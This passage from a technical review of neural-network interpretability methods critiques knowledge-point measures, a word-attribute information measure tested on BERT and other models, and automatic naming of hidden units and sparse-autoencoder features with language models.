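| Concentration | A mask or box around the object |
| Number of knowledge points | A marked background, which sets the threshold |
| Share of knowledge points on the object | A mask or box around the object |
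| Knowledge points in text | Words that the researchers marked as relevant |
| Word attributes | A concept database, corrected by hand |

Zhang and colleagues write that they define and quantify knowledge points "without any human annotations", but later note that the calculation requires an annotated foreground. They argue that this doesn't make comparisons between networks less fair. That is reasonable for photographs, since the same foreground box is used for every network, and drawing a box takes far less work than outlining wings, beaks and tails. "Without a list of concepts" would be a more accurate description.

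The labels for text are more of a concern, because deciding whether "though" matters to the sentiment of a film review usually takes more judgement than deciding where a bird ends. Zhang and colleagues chose the relevant words themselves and also hypothesised that students use more of them, so their expectations could have influenced the result. Using several annotators who didn't know the hypothesis would reduce this risk.

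A researcher could easily avoid one of these labels by comparing each cell with the average of the whole photograph instead of the background. In the earlier example with nine cells, the average is −2.68 nats, so with a threshold of 0.2 a cell has to score below −2.88. Three cells qualify, compared with four under the original rule. This count needs no labels, but it would miss much of a bird that fills the photograph, because the bird's own cells would lower the average and therefore the cutoff.

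### Attributes of a word

Guan and colleagues tried to measure what a network keeps, which required annotated concepts. They extended their word-information measure to test whether a hidden state encodes the exact word or only a property it shares with other words. For example, a state might encode that "unhappiness" is a negative emotion without distinguishing it from "grief".

A concept c is a set of words, X_c. For word i in a sentence, Guan and colleagues compare how well the hidden state s fits the actual word xᵢ, the words in the concept and random words:

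Aᵢ = log p(xᵢ|s) − average of log p(x′|s) over random words,

A_c = average of log p(x′|s) over X_c − average of log p(x′|s) over random words.

The difference r = Aᵢ − A_c is the information about the word that remains after removing what the concept accounts for. The random words cancel out, which leaves

r = log p(xᵢ|s) − average of log p(x′|s) over X_c.

Suppose log p is −2 for "unhappiness", averages −3.5 for negative emotions and averages −9 for nouns in general. Then r is 1.5 for negative emotions and 7 for nouns. The state fits other negative emotions almost as well as it fits "unhappiness", so it has kept the emotion more than the exact word.

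Guan and colleagues took the concepts from Microsoft Concept Graph, a database that groups words under general terms, and removed errors by hand. They applied the method to "unhappiness" in the phrase "domestic tension and unhappiness". In all four models, r fell from layer to layer. Guan and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the specific word to its attributes. BERT separated the attributes best. In every model except the transformer trained from scratch, "negative emotion" was the attribute that the hidden states used most.

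One word is too little evidence for a general claim about the models, and the fall in r may not be a separate finding. If p is the Gaussian noise that the measure fits to each word, the formula becomes

r = (average squared distance from xᵢ to the words in X_c) / (2σᵢ²),

where the distances are between word embeddings. These are the same at every layer, so only σᵢ can change. If the noise level doubles from one layer to the next, r falls to a quarter for every concept at once, and the order of the concepts stays the same throughout the network. The analysis would then repeat the original result, that later layers tolerate more noise, and the ranking of attributes would come from the embeddings alone. Calculating p from how far the hidden state moves when another real word replaces "unhappiness" would avoid this problem.

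### Automatic names

Kim and colleagues suggested that future work could find concepts automatically. Network Dissection already names hidden units automatically, but it chooses the names from a fixed list. Language models remove the need for the list. A researcher collects the texts or images that most activate a hidden unit and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. To check the description, the researcher has a second model use it to predict the unit's activations on new inputs, then compares the predictions with the real activations.

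Many researchers apply this procedure to the output of sparse autoencoders instead of single hidden units. Without labels, a sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each feature of a network as a weighted sum of a few of them. It avoids the assumption that each concept has its own hidden unit, which Fong and Vedaldi found to be wrong for most concepts. But the reconstruction is approximate, so anything the directions fail to capture is left unnamed.

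A description based on a hidden unit's strongest activations can be badly wrong about the rest. For example, if a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 photographs and its ten strongest activations all come from striped objects, a language model might label it a stripe detector. If 150 photographs contain stripes and the unit is active on 60 of them, stripes appear in 60 percent of the photographs that activate it, but only 40 percent of striped photographs activate it. Fong and Vedaldi give a real example of this problem, in which many photographs have an IoU of zero. They recommend showing examples from the whole range of scores, which is also good advice for descriptions written by a language model.

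Automatic naming therefore addresses much of the objection about cost and some of the one about incomplete lists. A language model can invent a phrase for a pattern that no dataset includes, although it may choose a familiar word when none fits. The names also don't measure how much of the input a layer has kept. A network could have a thousand well-named directions and still respond to pixels that no one would expect from the names.

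One could combine concept names with measures of information by computing CID for a single named direction. If v is the direction for "barred", one would replace the feature f with the number v · f and run the usual optimisation. In a linear layer, the pixels with the lowest scores would have the most influence on "barred". The map for the woodpecker would show where the network detects bars, and the feeder would appear only if the network partly misidentified it as bars.
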